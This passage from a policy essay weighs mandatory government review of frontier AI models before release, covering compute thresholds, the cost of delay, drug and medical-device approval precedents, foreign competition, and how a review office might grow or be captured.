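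A fixed computing threshold can also reach smaller firms over time, because the price of any given amount of computing falls. A training run of 10²⁶ operations cost around $100 million on the 2024 estimate and will cost less each year. Proponents often cite the rising cost of frontier models as proof that small firms will stay exempt. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), drawing on the research group Epoch AI, reports that the cost of a frontier training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020 and that single runs will pass $1 billion by 2027 if the trend holds. But frontier runs are getting more expensive because they use more computing power, which doesn't raise the cost of a run at a fixed threshold.

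Mondaq's article on the Illinois law reports that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations today and that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The number of companies will be smaller, since one developer may make several of those models. In the three states, a company with less than $500 million in revenue would still owe only the lighter duties. A bill without a revenue test could, by 2030, cover many firms that are not considered giants. Belfield expected legislators to raise the computing threshold over time. The June federal draft would have required the director of CAISI to recommend each year, starting in 2028, whether to update the key definitions.

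An update could also lower the threshold. David Sacks, who used to advise Trump on AI, wrote in October 2026 that Anthropic's draft bill would set it at 10²⁵ operations and "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He raised the point again on November 30. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that the leading models use about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites an Epoch AI count of 30 models already at or above 10²⁵.

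Whether Sacks is right about start-ups depends on whether the later draft bill keeps the thresholds in Anthropic's June framework, which covered only developers above a set level of revenue or spending. This remains unclear because Baker Botts attributes the thresholds to the framework alone. If the bill keeps them, a 10²⁵ line would bring in more models from large companies but hardly any start-ups. His objection is a serious one if the bill drops them.

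Safety proponents could have good reasons to want a lower threshold. Better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less computing power, and a model trained with well under 10²⁶ operations may one day have the abilities that now worry officials in the largest models. Newsom already made that argument in his veto message. Belfield concedes that his case for thresholds would weaken considerably if algorithms improved enough, or if developers learned to spread training across many smaller sites. Small firms are safe from review as long as dangerous models are expensive to train, and the people who most want review are also the most likely to notice when cheaper models become dangerous.

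## What it costs to delay a model's release

Even a company that can easily afford a review has to wait for the result, and so do its customers. Officials can mistakenly approve a model that then helps someone shut down a hospital's computers, or mistakenly hold back a harmless one while doctors go without software that reads scans better. Better tests reduce both errors, but with the tests they already have, officials can approve fewer harmful models only by delaying more harmless ones.

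Critics argue that officials will lean toward delay because the public blames them more for harmful releases than for delays. Neil Chilson, writing in Out of Control, says that the FDA takes the blame when a drug has an unexpected effect, but nobody blames it for the "invisible graveyard" of patients who die waiting for approval of a treatment that works. Ross Marchand of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance makes the same case in a Washington Examiner opinion article, *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026). He quotes two Hoover Institution scholars, who wrote in 2007 that a fearful regulator demands unnecessary tests "to provide himself with cover should anything go wrong." As evidence, he points out that the FDA approved 46 new drugs in 2025, four fewer than the year before, although the number in testing had risen from about 11,000 before the pandemic to more than 14,000.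 The agency's timidity could explain these figures, but they could also mean that many of the newer drugs haven't finished their trials or don't work.

The bias is plausible, though it would probably be weaker for AI models than for drugs. Chilson recalls that more than 1,000 AIDS patients and activists protested outside the FDA's headquarters in 1988 to demand experimental treatments. They knew which drugs they wanted and who was blocking access to them. A delayed frontier model would have even more vocal supporters, including a developer losing sales every day and customers who already knew about the model from its announcement.

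### Checking the drug and aircraft comparisons

Chilson's main example of harm from delay is propranolol, a beta blocker. He says the FDA first approved it in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and didn't approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. He attributes thousands of deaths a year to this and related delays. He then contrasts the 10 to 15 years a typical drug takes to develop with AI models, which "often come and go in just 10-15 months."

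The 10 to 15 years in the National Academies sentence that Chilson quotes cover everything from a drug's discovery to its registration, including years of laboratory work and clinical trials, not just the wait at the FDA. One common breakdown gives about 13 years, with only about 18 months between the company's application and the launch. Chilson also compares a drug's development time with a model's time on the market. The useful comparison is between the length of a review and the product's time on the market, though even an 18-month review would take longer than the model stays on the market.

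He can fairly reply that companies run many of the trials because the FDA requires them. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, agree that the main cost of this kind of regulation comes from the experiments before the agency's decision, and much less from the decision itself. An AI law that required long new tests would therefore delay releases even if officials ruled on the results immediately.

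Daniel Castro's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* says that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft, while AI companies often measure development in months. His figure matches the FAA's *Airworthiness Certification*, but those years overlap with the manufacturer's own work, and the manufacturer would have spent much of that time on the aircraft even without a regulator. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) describes a seven-phase process in which the agency works closely with the applicant throughout. An application for an airliner is valid for five years, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *14 C.F.R. Subpart B* allows longer if the product needs more time for "design, development, and testing".

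According to the FAA, certifying a changed version of an approved aircraft design typically takes three to five years. The Boeing 737 MAX, which the agency describes as having minor changes from its predecessor, took from January 2012 to March 2017. AI companies modify their models frequently, so requiring review of every substantial update could cause more delay than reviewing the original model. A long review can also fail to prevent a harmful release, as when two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

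### How much of a model's life a review would take

The federal bills with a fixed review period propose one or two months. Chilson says a model stays on sale for 10 to 15 months. If so, and if its replacement arrives on schedule, the review takes about 7% to 20% of the model's commercial life.

| Length of review | Model that would sell for 10 months | Model that would sell for 15 months |
|---|---|---|
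| 30 days | 10% | 7% |
| 60 days | 20% | 13% |

These are large shares for a company that has spent a billion dollars on training. But they overstate the loss if officials review every frontier model, because each model's replacement is delayed too. The older model stays on sale for an extra month or two and makes up some of what it lost at the start. The developer's schedule shifts once, when the review system begins, and every launch after that comes 30 days later than it would have.

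Users get every improvement 30 days late, but they can still use existing models in the meantime, so their loss is the difference between the new model and the best one already available. That loss may be small for a routine upgrade. It could be very large if the new model can do something valuable that no earlier one could, such as finding a flaw in hospital software before criminals do. Chilson is right that an honest safety assessment has to count such losses, because some of the delayed benefits are themselves safety benefits.

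### When the wait is worth it

A review pays for itself if the expected harm it prevents is greater than the value lost by waiting. Write *v* for the value lost per day, *D* for the number of days, *H* for the size of the harm and Δ*p* for the amount by which the review lowers the chance of that harm. Leaving aside the cost of the testing itself, the review is worth having if

Δ*p* × *H* > *v* × *D*.

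If each day of waiting costs society $100 million, a 30-day review causes a delay that costs $3 billion. If the danger is a cyberattack or an epidemic that would do $500 billion of damage, the review breaks even when it lowers the chance of that disaster by 0.6 percentage points, say from 1% to 0.4%. That means preventing one such disaster in about 167 reviews, or about one every eight years if officials reviewed 20 models a year.

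All these inputs are invented, and the answer moves a long way when they change.

| Change from the first case | Cost of waiting | Break-even fall in the chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3 billion | 0.6 percentage points |
| Review takes 60 days | $6 billion | 1.2 points |
| A day's delay costs $10 million | $300 million | 0.06 points |
| A day's delay costs $1 billion | $30 billion | 6 points |
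| The harm would be $5 trillion | $3 billion | 0.06 points |
| The harm would be $50 billion | $3 billion | 6 points |
| The harm would be $1 billion | $3 billion | None; waiting costs more than the harm |

The last row uses the amount of property damage that the FRONTIER Act counts as a catastrophe. At $100 million a day, delaying a model for a month would cost about $3 billion, which is too much even if the review were certain to prevent a $1 billion accident. The case for making every frontier model wait therefore depends on much larger disasters. For smaller ones, it makes more sense to allow the release and rely on an emergency power like the one in the FRONTIER Act.

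A model with $20 billion in yearly sales brings in about $55 million a day, but a day's delay would lose less than that because most customers would keep paying for the older version during a review. But sales leave out what customers gain beyond the price they pay. Delay does the most harm when people are dying for want of the product. *Peltzman Revisited*, a working paper on the costs of drug regulation, estimates that the accelerated approval of Covid vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. An AI model could conceivably have benefits that large one day, but few releases will.

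The reduction in the chance of harm is harder to estimate because it depends on three probabilities: that the model would cause the disaster if released, that reviewers would notice the danger, and that their response would prevent it. If these are 2%, 50% and 60%, the review reduces the chance of disaster by 0.6 percentage points. A review beforehand adds less when a company runs the model on its own servers, because the company can withdraw it when trouble appears. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so the same delay gives more protection.

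The calculation so far assumes that officials always release harmless models on time. If they instead had a 5% chance of holding a harmless model for another 200 days, the expected cost would rise by $1 billion and the break-even point would rise from 0.6 to 0.8 points. If Chilson is right about timid officials, such delays will make review cost more than the scheduled 30 days alone would.

### What approval rules did to drugs and devices

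The most famous estimate of the cost of approval requirements is in Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused birth defects in Europe, Congress required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. The number of new chemical compounds reaching American patients fell from an average of 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 in 1963–70. To estimate how much of the drop the law caused, Peltzman built a statistical model that predicted the number of new drugs from the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the number of compounds already available. Fitted to the years before the law and projected forward, it predicted about 41 new compounds a year, so he attributed the whole shortfall to the law. After weighing the lost benefits of good drugs against the money patients saved by not buying ineffective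 ones, he concluded that the law cost consumers as much as a 5–10% tax on their drug purchases.

Peltzman's model rests on 15 yearly observations, which is very few for projecting eight years ahead. New compounds had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Peltzman says his variables explain that earlier fall, but a reader could reasonably suspect that the law did not start the decline. Other economists later proposed rival explanations, including that researchers had already made the easier discoveries. A comparison with Britain gives him some support, since American introductions fell from 1.13 times the British number in 1960–61 to 0.52 times in 1966–71.

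The paper is a weaker guide to AI than its fame suggests. Peltzman left the law's effect on drug safety to a longer study, so his estimate of its benefits omits safety gains, the kind of benefit model review is meant to provide. The main new burden in 1962 was proving that a drug works. Under the main AI bills, reviewers would look for dangers, and developers wouldn't have to prove that their models work well.

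Better data exist for medical devices. Ariel Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) compares FDA approval times for the first device of a new kind and those that follow it. Approval takes 34%, or 7.2 months, longer for the pioneers, which implies a wait of about 28 months rather than 21. Stern puts the cost of the extra delay at more than 7% of the total cost of bringing a high-risk device to market. According to the Smith School of Business' *Counting the costs and opportunities of medical tech regulation*, the delay uses up 16–21% of the time a pioneer could expect to have the market to itself. A 60-day review would use up a similar share of an AI model's life.

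FDA approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was, and they fell substantially once the agency published objective guidelines. An earlier conference version, *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty*, puts the fall at about 40% and links it to clarity about what an application should contain. The first AI models to go through mandatory review would probably wait longest, while officials worked out what to ask for. Publishing the tests in advance would shorten the wait, but it would also help developers train their models to pass. The classified benchmark in the June executive order would make that harder, but it would leave developers unsure what their models had to do to pass.

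Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied what happened when the FDA relaxed its rules for certain kinds of medical device. The agency sorts devices into three classes. High-risk Class III devices generally need clinical evidence and approval, at an average cost of $75 million according to a survey of mostly young companies. For a Class II device, a company usually only has to show that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which costs $24 million on average and delays the launch by ten months. For a Class I device, a company generally just registers its factory. Rogers compared devices that moved down a class with similar ones that did not, before and after the change.

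For the 12 device types that the FDA moved from Class III to Class II on its own initiative, patents and new submissions rose by 140–315%. Many more companies entered, and the smallest and least experienced gained most. Serious injuries and deaths showed no statistically significant change overall, although the preferred estimate suggests that hospitalizations rose. Too few of these devices could be matched with medical procedures to tell whether they had become riskier or doctors were using them more. When devices moved from Class II to Class I, hospitalizations fell by 61–71%. Rogers thinks manufacturers took more care because they had lost a legal defence that came with FDA clearance, so patients could sue them more easily.

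This is the strongest evidence that lighter review can increase innovation without making products more dangerous, though the safety finding is less certain. In *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, a set of slides about an earlier version of the paper, the Brookings Institution economist Fiedler points out that the FDA's injury database began to include more types of report in the 1990s, around the time when many Class II devices moved to a lower class, so injury counts from before and after may not be comparable. Rogers replies in the later version that injuries did not fall after a 2015 round of deregulation that left manufacturers' legal exposure unchanged, as one would expect if the earlier result was due to liability rather than reporting. Fiedler also doubts that the Class III results apply to other Class III devices, because the FDA chose unusual ones to downgrade.

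That doubt matters more for AI. Rogers studied established devices that the FDA had come to regard as safer than their class. He estimates that moving a device from Class III to Class II begins to improve safety only about 30 years after the device first appears, and moving one from Class II to Class I only after about 63 years. He warns that relaxing the rules early, while people are still discovering how a product fails, can raise risk. These estimates come from a small number of device types and don't apply literally to software, but frontier models are plainly at an early stage. His results support relaxing review of AI models as experience accumulates, but they provide little evidence about whether to start it.

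Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, weigh the delay from testing against what doctors and patients learn from it. They compare the medical device market in the United States with that in the European Union, where companies had to do less testing before launch. In their economic model, American policy is indistinguishable from the one that gives the greatest total benefit, and Europe would gain from more testing. Even a seller can gain more from a review that buyers trust than it loses from the delay.

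### What approval adds, and where it fits AI badly

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, has spent much of his career studying the FDA. With Carson Ezell, he defines approval regulation as a system in which companies must run tests and a regulator uses the results to decide whether they may go on to the next step, such as selling the product. The testing requirement and the approval decision strengthen each other. Regulators can insist on good tests because a company needs the results to get its product approved. The company tests more than it otherwise would because the regulator is harder to satisfy than its own managers. A drug company with ten compounds in development also has a strong reason to stay on good terms with the regulator, and the same would be true of an AI developer that plans a new model every few months.

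Approval can also produce knowledge that the market would not. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that much of what is known about how drugs work comes from research that companies had to do to get approval. The institute, which is critical of large technology companies, thinks a regulator has the most influence just before a product goes on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite drug figures that support this. Companies promised 85 further studies when the FDA approved their drugs in 2008, but five years later they had completed only 26. Approval may also increase sales, since it gives buyers more reason to trust an unfamiliar company's product. This would matter most to the newer AI firms that critics of review want to protect.

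Carpenter and Ezell nevertheless doubt that drug-style approval would suit frontier AI as things stood in 2024. Every pill of a drug contains the same molecule, but an AI model changes whenever someone trains it further or connects it to new tools. That makes it hard to decide when a changed version needs fresh approval or whether the evidence about the old one still applies. Thieves can also steal a rejected AI model and use it, whereas a rejected drug sits harmlessly on a shelf.

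Their greatest concerns are enforcement and the lack of established ways to measure catastrophic risk. Doctors have good statistics on how often drugs damage the liver, but no comparable data exist for disasters that have never occurred, and testers tend to examine the scenarios they have already imagined. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, supervisors' stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Government also has far less information about AI developers than about banks, which are overseen by more than 60,000 examiners. In the break-even calculation, these problems mean that a review lowers the chance of harm by less, and that any estimate of the reduction is a guess.

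Some features of the industry favour requiring approval before release. Only a few companies train frontier models, they are easy to identify, and their training runs use so much computing power that data centre owners can notice them. Carpenter and Ezell say that their doubts are not an "impossibility result", and they expect regulators to learn from lighter rules first. American drug law developed that way. The federal government got the power to remove drugs from the market in 1906 but had no general veto over new ones until the 1930s. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that this gradual approach is risky for AI because the first severe accident might be hard to recover from.

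The AI Now Institute thinks FDA-style approval suits particular applications, such as a program that reads X-rays, much better than the general-purpose models they are built on, because officials can check whether an application works. If approval applied to applications instead of models, the cost would fall on the companies that build those applications, many of which are small.

### Ways to shorten the wait

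Supporters of review can limit the delay by putting a deadline in the law, as the American AI Security Act does with deemed approval. American drug law once had a similar rule. Before 1962, as Peltzman recounts, the FDA had at most 180 days to refuse a new drug, and Congress removed the limit in the same amendments that he blames for the fall in new drugs. The FDA kept thalidomide off the American market while the deadline was in force, so an agency working under a deadline can still stop a dangerous product.

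A review deadline has less effect if it runs only from the date an application is complete, because an anxious agency can keep asking for more information. It also doesn't shorten the testing developers must do before they apply, and a shorter review may find less. Cutting the wait from 60 days to 30 halves the losses from delay, but if it also halves the chance of noticing a danger, the review's benefits are no greater relative to those losses.

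Another way to reduce the delay is to run the review while the company prepares its launch. A developer with a finished model still has to run its own safety tests, build a product around the model and arrange enough computing power to serve customers. If that work takes 45 days and officials get access on the first day, a 30-day review causes no delay and a 60-day review delays the launch by 15 days. The FAA's practice of working alongside manufacturers is a precedent. But developers often keep adjusting a model until shortly before release, so officials may examine a version that nobody will use. They could test an early version for dangerous abilities and then check only whether later changes had added any.

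A parallel review works best when the developer wants to cooperate, and Castro says that the major developers have generally not objected to giving officials access. They fear what officials will do next. If a parallel review has no power to stop the launch, it causes very little delay but may also prevent very little harm.

### Foreign and open-weight models

Castro also argues that a delay in the United States would not stop progress elsewhere. Foreign companies would keep producing frontier models, and anyone could download the open-weight ones. American developers would carry the burden, while determined criminals would get similar abilities from other sources. He compares this with attempts to restrict encryption in mainstream American products, which did little to keep it from people who wanted it.

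This argument's strength depends on how far behind the competitors are, and Castro gives no figure. If the leading American developer is 12 months ahead, a 30-day review leaves it with 11. If it is three months ahead, a 30-day review takes away a third of its lead and a 60-day review takes away two thirds. The lag that matters for safety may also differ from the one that matters for business. A foreign model could be nearly as good at writing software but far behind at designing a pathogen, or the other way round, so a single score for general ability isn't enough to measure both lags.

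The delay from a review need not grow over time. If a developer can use its new model internally while officials examine it, work on the next one continues and each public release comes 30 days late. Its lead over foreign rivals shrinks once and then stays the same. Delays could add up if the rule also covers internal use, as with the wait Amodei suggested before a new model may help build its successor. Three generations with a 60-day wait each could set a developer back up to six months, enough to erase a modest lead unless rivals accept the same rule. Critics who worry about China have more reason to oppose that proposal than a short wait before public release.

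Competition also limits how much a delay can protect the public. If an open-weight model with the same dangerous ability will appear in six months, holding back an American model protects people for six months at most. The delay is still useful if people use the time to prepare. Suppose a new model can break into a widely used type of hospital software, and the manufacturer needs two months to repair the software and get the repair installed. A 60-day delay then protects the hospitals even after rival models gain the same ability. If nobody repairs anything, or if the rival model is only a month behind, most of the benefit disappears. A review that finds a danger is therefore much more useful if officials can warn the people who have to defend against it.

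American rules could also affect some foreign developers. Peltzman noted that most new British drugs came from companies with substantial sales in the United States, so the cost of meeting American rules could discourage companies from introducing a drug in either country. A foreign AI company that wants paying American customers could face the same review as its American rivals. A foreign company that puts its model online for anyone to download has much less to lose by ignoring the review requirement.

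For this reason, Carpenter and Ezell think international agreement matters far more for AI than for medicine. They warn that laboratories and data centres might move to countries with lighter rules. In drug regulation, by contrast, Europe tightened rules that had long been less demanding than those of the United States, and many observers now consider the European system stricter. That change took decades, far longer than any AI developer could expect to keep its lead.

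## How a review office could grow beyond its first task

The wait for review would stay at one month only if the office kept to the job Congress gave it. Critics doubt that it would, and their warnings about bureaucracy combine three predictions: the office will gain staff and money, its remit will spread to new risks and smaller firms, and several agencies will end up regulating the same models. Any of these could happen without the others. The office might use more staff to do its original job better, for example, or it could gain sweeping powers while staying very small.

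### Staff and budget

The economist William Niskanen gave the classic account of why agencies grow in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971). He assumed that the head of an agency wants the largest possible budget, because pay, prestige and influence tend to rise with it. Legislators know roughly what the agency's work is worth to them, but only the agency knows what the work costs. The agency can therefore offer them a set amount of work for a set budget, and they will accept any offer worth at least its price.

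Suppose an office spends $6 million on each review. The first review of the year is worth $10 million to the public, and each later one is worth $200,000 less, because the office starts with the most dangerous models. It should stop after about 20, when another review would be worth no more than it costs. Those 20 cost $120 million and are worth about $160 million. Niskanen's agency head would instead ask for $240 million to do 40 reviews, worth about $240 million in all. Legislators would be no worse off than with no office, so they would agree, and the losses on the last 20 reviews would cancel the gain from the first 20. More generally, if the *n*th review is worth *a* − *bn* and each costs *c*, the best number is (*a* − *c*)/*b*, and Niskanen's office does twice that many as long as the last one still has some value.

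A budget that rose faster than the number or difficulty of the reviews would be evidence for this theory. CAISI's appropriation was $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, even though the models it tests became far more capable. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that wants a stronger CAISI, counts about $15 million because it includes half of a $10 million loan, which covers two years, from a government technology fund.

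| Budget or proposal | Amount per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, fiscal 2026 appropriation | $10 million | FedScoop |
| CAISI, including half of the loan | About $15 million | Institute for Progress |
| H.R. 9363, a House bill to put CAISI into law | $20 million | FedScoop |
| President's request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million | Institute for Progress |
| Estimated need for basic evaluations | $26 million | Institute for Progress |
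| Estimated need for all assigned tasks | $84 million | Institute for Progress |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | $100 million | Transformer |

The British equivalent, the UK AI Security Institute, has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts CAISI's budget at one-eighth of the British one. The two ratios differ mainly because the Associated Press leaves out the loan, and both imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. The Institute for Progress estimates that a technical expert costs the government about $350,000 a year with overheads, so $15 million would pay for about 43 experts and leave nothing for computers.

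Even Congress's behaviour doesn't fit Niskanen's model very well. In the model, legislators overpay because they don't know an agency's costs. Obernolte, who sponsored H.R. 9363, thinks CAISI will eventually need about $100 million a year and offered an amendment to provide it, but he withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say exactly what the office would need. According to Transformer, a House rule also kept the bill from exceeding the Appropriations Committee's $20 million ceiling.

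The main review bills have no official estimate of their running costs because they haven't advanced far enough to require one from the Congressional Budget Office. The June executive order provides no funding. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the software-flaw clearinghouse that the order requires it to set up.

People with different politics think the present office is too small. *Check Before Launch*, from Third Way, a centre-left think tank that wants mandatory vetting, says $15 million is too little for reliable, systematic assessment. The conservative America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* objects that CAISI lacks statutory authorization and proper funding. The British institute, which has more money, seems to find more vulnerabilities. Transformer notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's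 published reports on their 2026 models credit it with finding several and CAISI with none, though CAISI may have found some that the companies didn't mention. The British institute has no direct power to regulate, so a testing office can grow this large without that power.

A critic who accepts all this can still worry that a legal duty to review models would give the office reasons to grow. Under deemed approval, supporters could cite every model released unexamined as a reason for a bigger budget. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a framework of this kind, observes that the review binds developers only in proportion to CAISI's capacity. CAISI would need enough staff to keep pace with every frontier release. Supporters can also choose comparisons that favor a larger budget. The Institute for Progress calculates that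 the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its budget to the work as Britain does. The institute asks for only a tenth of that, but a later advocate could use the same comparison to ask for the full amount.

### New risks and smaller firms

An office with security clearances, test equipment and access to unreleased models can take on a new question more easily than anyone starting from nothing, so it will probably end up handling the next scare. The Institute for Progress's plan for CAISI includes a milder form of this. Most of the early work would be building tests, some of which would last for years. The staff who built them could then move to new priorities, so the office wouldn't shrink when its first task got easier.

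Some supporters want a review office to have broad responsibilities from the start. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) proposes an expert agency that would handle safety testing, market competition and data protection, and prepare for future technologies. The Future of AI Innovation Act would establish CAISI in law and assign its parent institute work on watermarks for AI-generated content, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. The bill also calls for prize competitions and at least 20 public datasets.

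Readers can test the prediction by comparing an office's original duties with its later ones and checking who added the new ones. Officials stretching vague words in a statute is a different problem from Congress voting to add duties. CAISI's duties have mostly changed in focus. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 to work on AI safety and trust, and in 2025 the Trump administration dropped "safety" from its name and turned it toward standards and national security. NIST's website says its current mission includes guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Developers' duties have shrunk at least once, when Trump, on his first day back in office, rescinded Biden's October 2023 order requiring frontier developers to share safety test results with the government.

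The range of AI risks under federal study has widened since June 2026. Executive Order 14409 dealt only with cyberattack. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that by early November Trump had set up the Super Intelligence Force, whose subjects include finance, energy, transport, agriculture and the water supply. The Force will write a report and doesn't review models, but it could recommend that another body review them. Dean Ball argues in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the order's voluntary programme had become licensing in practice within weeks. But the Commerce Department used existing export-control law to restrict Anthropic's models, so narrower wording in the order would not have prevented those restrictions.

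Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, cites China as a warning. Beijing began requiring platforms to register their algorithms in 2022 and added security assessments for public chatbots in 2023. Regulators then withheld approval until they were satisfied with a model's safety and politics, which turned registration into licensing. Loesel, an analyst at a free-market institute in Florida, concludes that "government chokepoints expand if left unchecked". China's regulators face no independent courts or opposition party, so their record is weak evidence about an American office, which would face both.

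A closer precedent is the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, an interagency body that reviews foreign takeovers for threats to national security. President Ford created it in 1975 to study foreign investment. In 1988, after a Japanese company tried to buy an American chipmaker, Congress gave the president power to block takeovers, and the committee began reviewing them. Companies generally filed voluntarily, and the first stage of review lasted 30 days. In 2018, amid worry about Chinese investors, Congress extended the committee's reach to some minority stakes and to property near military sites, made some filings mandatory, and lengthened the first stage to 45 days. Executive Order 14409 also starts with a voluntary review lasting up to 30 days.

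By contrast, Congress closed the Civil Aeronautics Board. Under a 1938 law, the board decided which airlines could fly between states, on which routes and at what fares, and for forty years it let no new major airline in. Congress voted in 1978 to remove its powers in stages, and the board shut at the end of 1984.

Passengers could see how much the Civil Aeronautics Board added to fares, because airlines that flew only within California or Texas were outside its authority and charged roughly half as much for similar distances. The board's own chairman, the economist Alfred Kahn, wanted to dismantle it, and the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 set a date for closing it. There is no similar way to measure what is lost when security reviews by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States keep investors away. Each expansion of that committee's powers followed a deal or a rival country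 that alarmed Congress. Voters wanted cheaper tickets but not less safe planes, and Congress kept the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates aircraft safety.

An AI review office would probably be as hard to abolish as a safety agency or the investment committee, because nobody would see the disasters it prevented. But it would first have to become important. In 1995 Congress closed its own Office of Technology Assessment, which advised members on science for about $22 million a year. That office had no binding powers and few influential supporters, and CAISI is now much more like it than like the investment committee. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that this could change quickly if "some scary thing happens" and Congress decides to build CAISI up.

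### Several agencies regulating the same models

Different agencies come to regulate the same general-purpose technology because it affects all their missions. A model that can find flaws in software concerns the NSA, the agencies that protect the power grid and those that supervise banks. Congressional committees add to this overlap, since each has reason to give new work to an agency it oversees. The American AI Security Act is before the Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees, while the Science Committee approved the bill to put CAISI into law.

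Executive Order 14409, as published in the Federal Register, gives roles to 12 bodies, counting agencies such as the NSA as part of their departments. Five are cabinet departments (War, Homeland Security, Treasury, Commerce and Justice), and the other seven are mostly White House offices. Much of their work under the order is defending the government's own computers. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which is part of Homeland Security, lead the work on model review. They consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The order does not name CAISI, which is part of that institute and has been testing models.

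The main bills choose different reviewers. Gottheimer and Lawler would have the NSA review models, Hawley and Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy do it, and Obernolte and Trahan would use private verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department. Together the order and these bills would involve six departments. No single law would create all of that, but Congress could easily pass one bill and leave the order in force.

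Overlap does harm when two agencies make a developer run the same test, or when one objects to a release the other has accepted. There were signs of the second problem in mid-2026. Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had to negotiate with many agencies that were "sometimes at odds". Persuasion's *We Need An AI Regulator* says nobody could tell who had final authority to make rules for AI. This happened without any new review statute. The essay proposes a deliberately designed regulator, which could be a new body or an addition to an existing one. The administration's response so far is the Super Intelligence Force, a thirteenth body with vice-chairs from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office.

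### Thierer's case against a federal AI agency

In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "White House Overreach on AI"* (2024), Thierer begins by counting 2.2 million civilian workers in 436 federal departments, many of which already apply product-recall powers, consumer protection law and civil rights law to AI. He wants Congress to give these agencies a chance before it adds another. *Reason* quotes one of his favourite comparisons, that the country had no "Federal Internet Agency" during the digital revolution and did very well.

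He and Neil Chilson explain the theory behind this in the Federalist Society's *The Problem with AI Licensing*. The usual reason for creating an agency is specialization, so a new one needs expertise that no existing agency has. AI has a common technical core, but deciding how much risk to accept in a self-driving car requires knowledge of roads, and in a medical program, knowledge of medicine. Transport and health agencies already have that knowledge. An agency responsible for every use of AI would have to duplicate the expertise of all such agencies, and it would in effect legislate for the whole economy.

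This is a strong argument against the agency that Ramzanali and Lenhart have in mind, but a much weaker one against an office that checks a few frontier models for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. That work needs specialist knowledge, because testers have to know how to get a model to reveal abilities it doesn't show in ordinary use, and highway regulators have no reason to learn this. By Thierer and Chilson's test, there could be a case for a small office. The number of federal employees doesn't help settle the matter, since very few of them could do the testing.

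In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues ask how the scope of AI rules can "avoid ballooning" when the aims include safety, privacy, fairness and accuracy, which partly conflict. They also examine whether the government could carry out four popular proposals: disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. They consider both whether the methods exist and whether agencies can use them. They find that no federal agency is well placed or has the resources to do the auditing, and that the independence and accuracy of private auditors are notoriously hard to guarantee. Licensing is also difficult because officials would need standards for a general-purpose model that hold whatever people use it for, and experts haven't agreed on any.

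Guha and colleagues nevertheless come close to Thierer's position when they advise against creating a super-agency for AI. They would start with reporting of harmful incidents and government oversight of private audits. But Thierer treats the size of existing agencies as evidence of capacity, while Guha and colleagues think the capacity to audit AI has yet to be built, wherever Congress puts it.

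Their essay dates from the Biden years, and CAISI has since gained experience and some well-regarded researchers. According to Transformer, CAISI's head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI. But Ball wrote in the summer of 2026 that he knew of nobody in the administration who had worked at a frontier lab, and that CAISI's staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the crisis over Anthropic's Mythos model. In April the White House had removed a former Anthropic researcher four days after he took charge of CAISI. Hiring more experts won't help much if officials ignore the ones they have.

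### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when firms shape their regulator's decisions to their own advantage. George Stigler explained the economics in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). A rule that keeps out competitors may be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to each of a few established firms but cost each customer only a few dollars, so the firms hire lobbyists and the customers don't notice. Stigler concluded that industries generally acquire regulation and then run it for their own benefit. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which excluded new airlines for forty years, is a common example.

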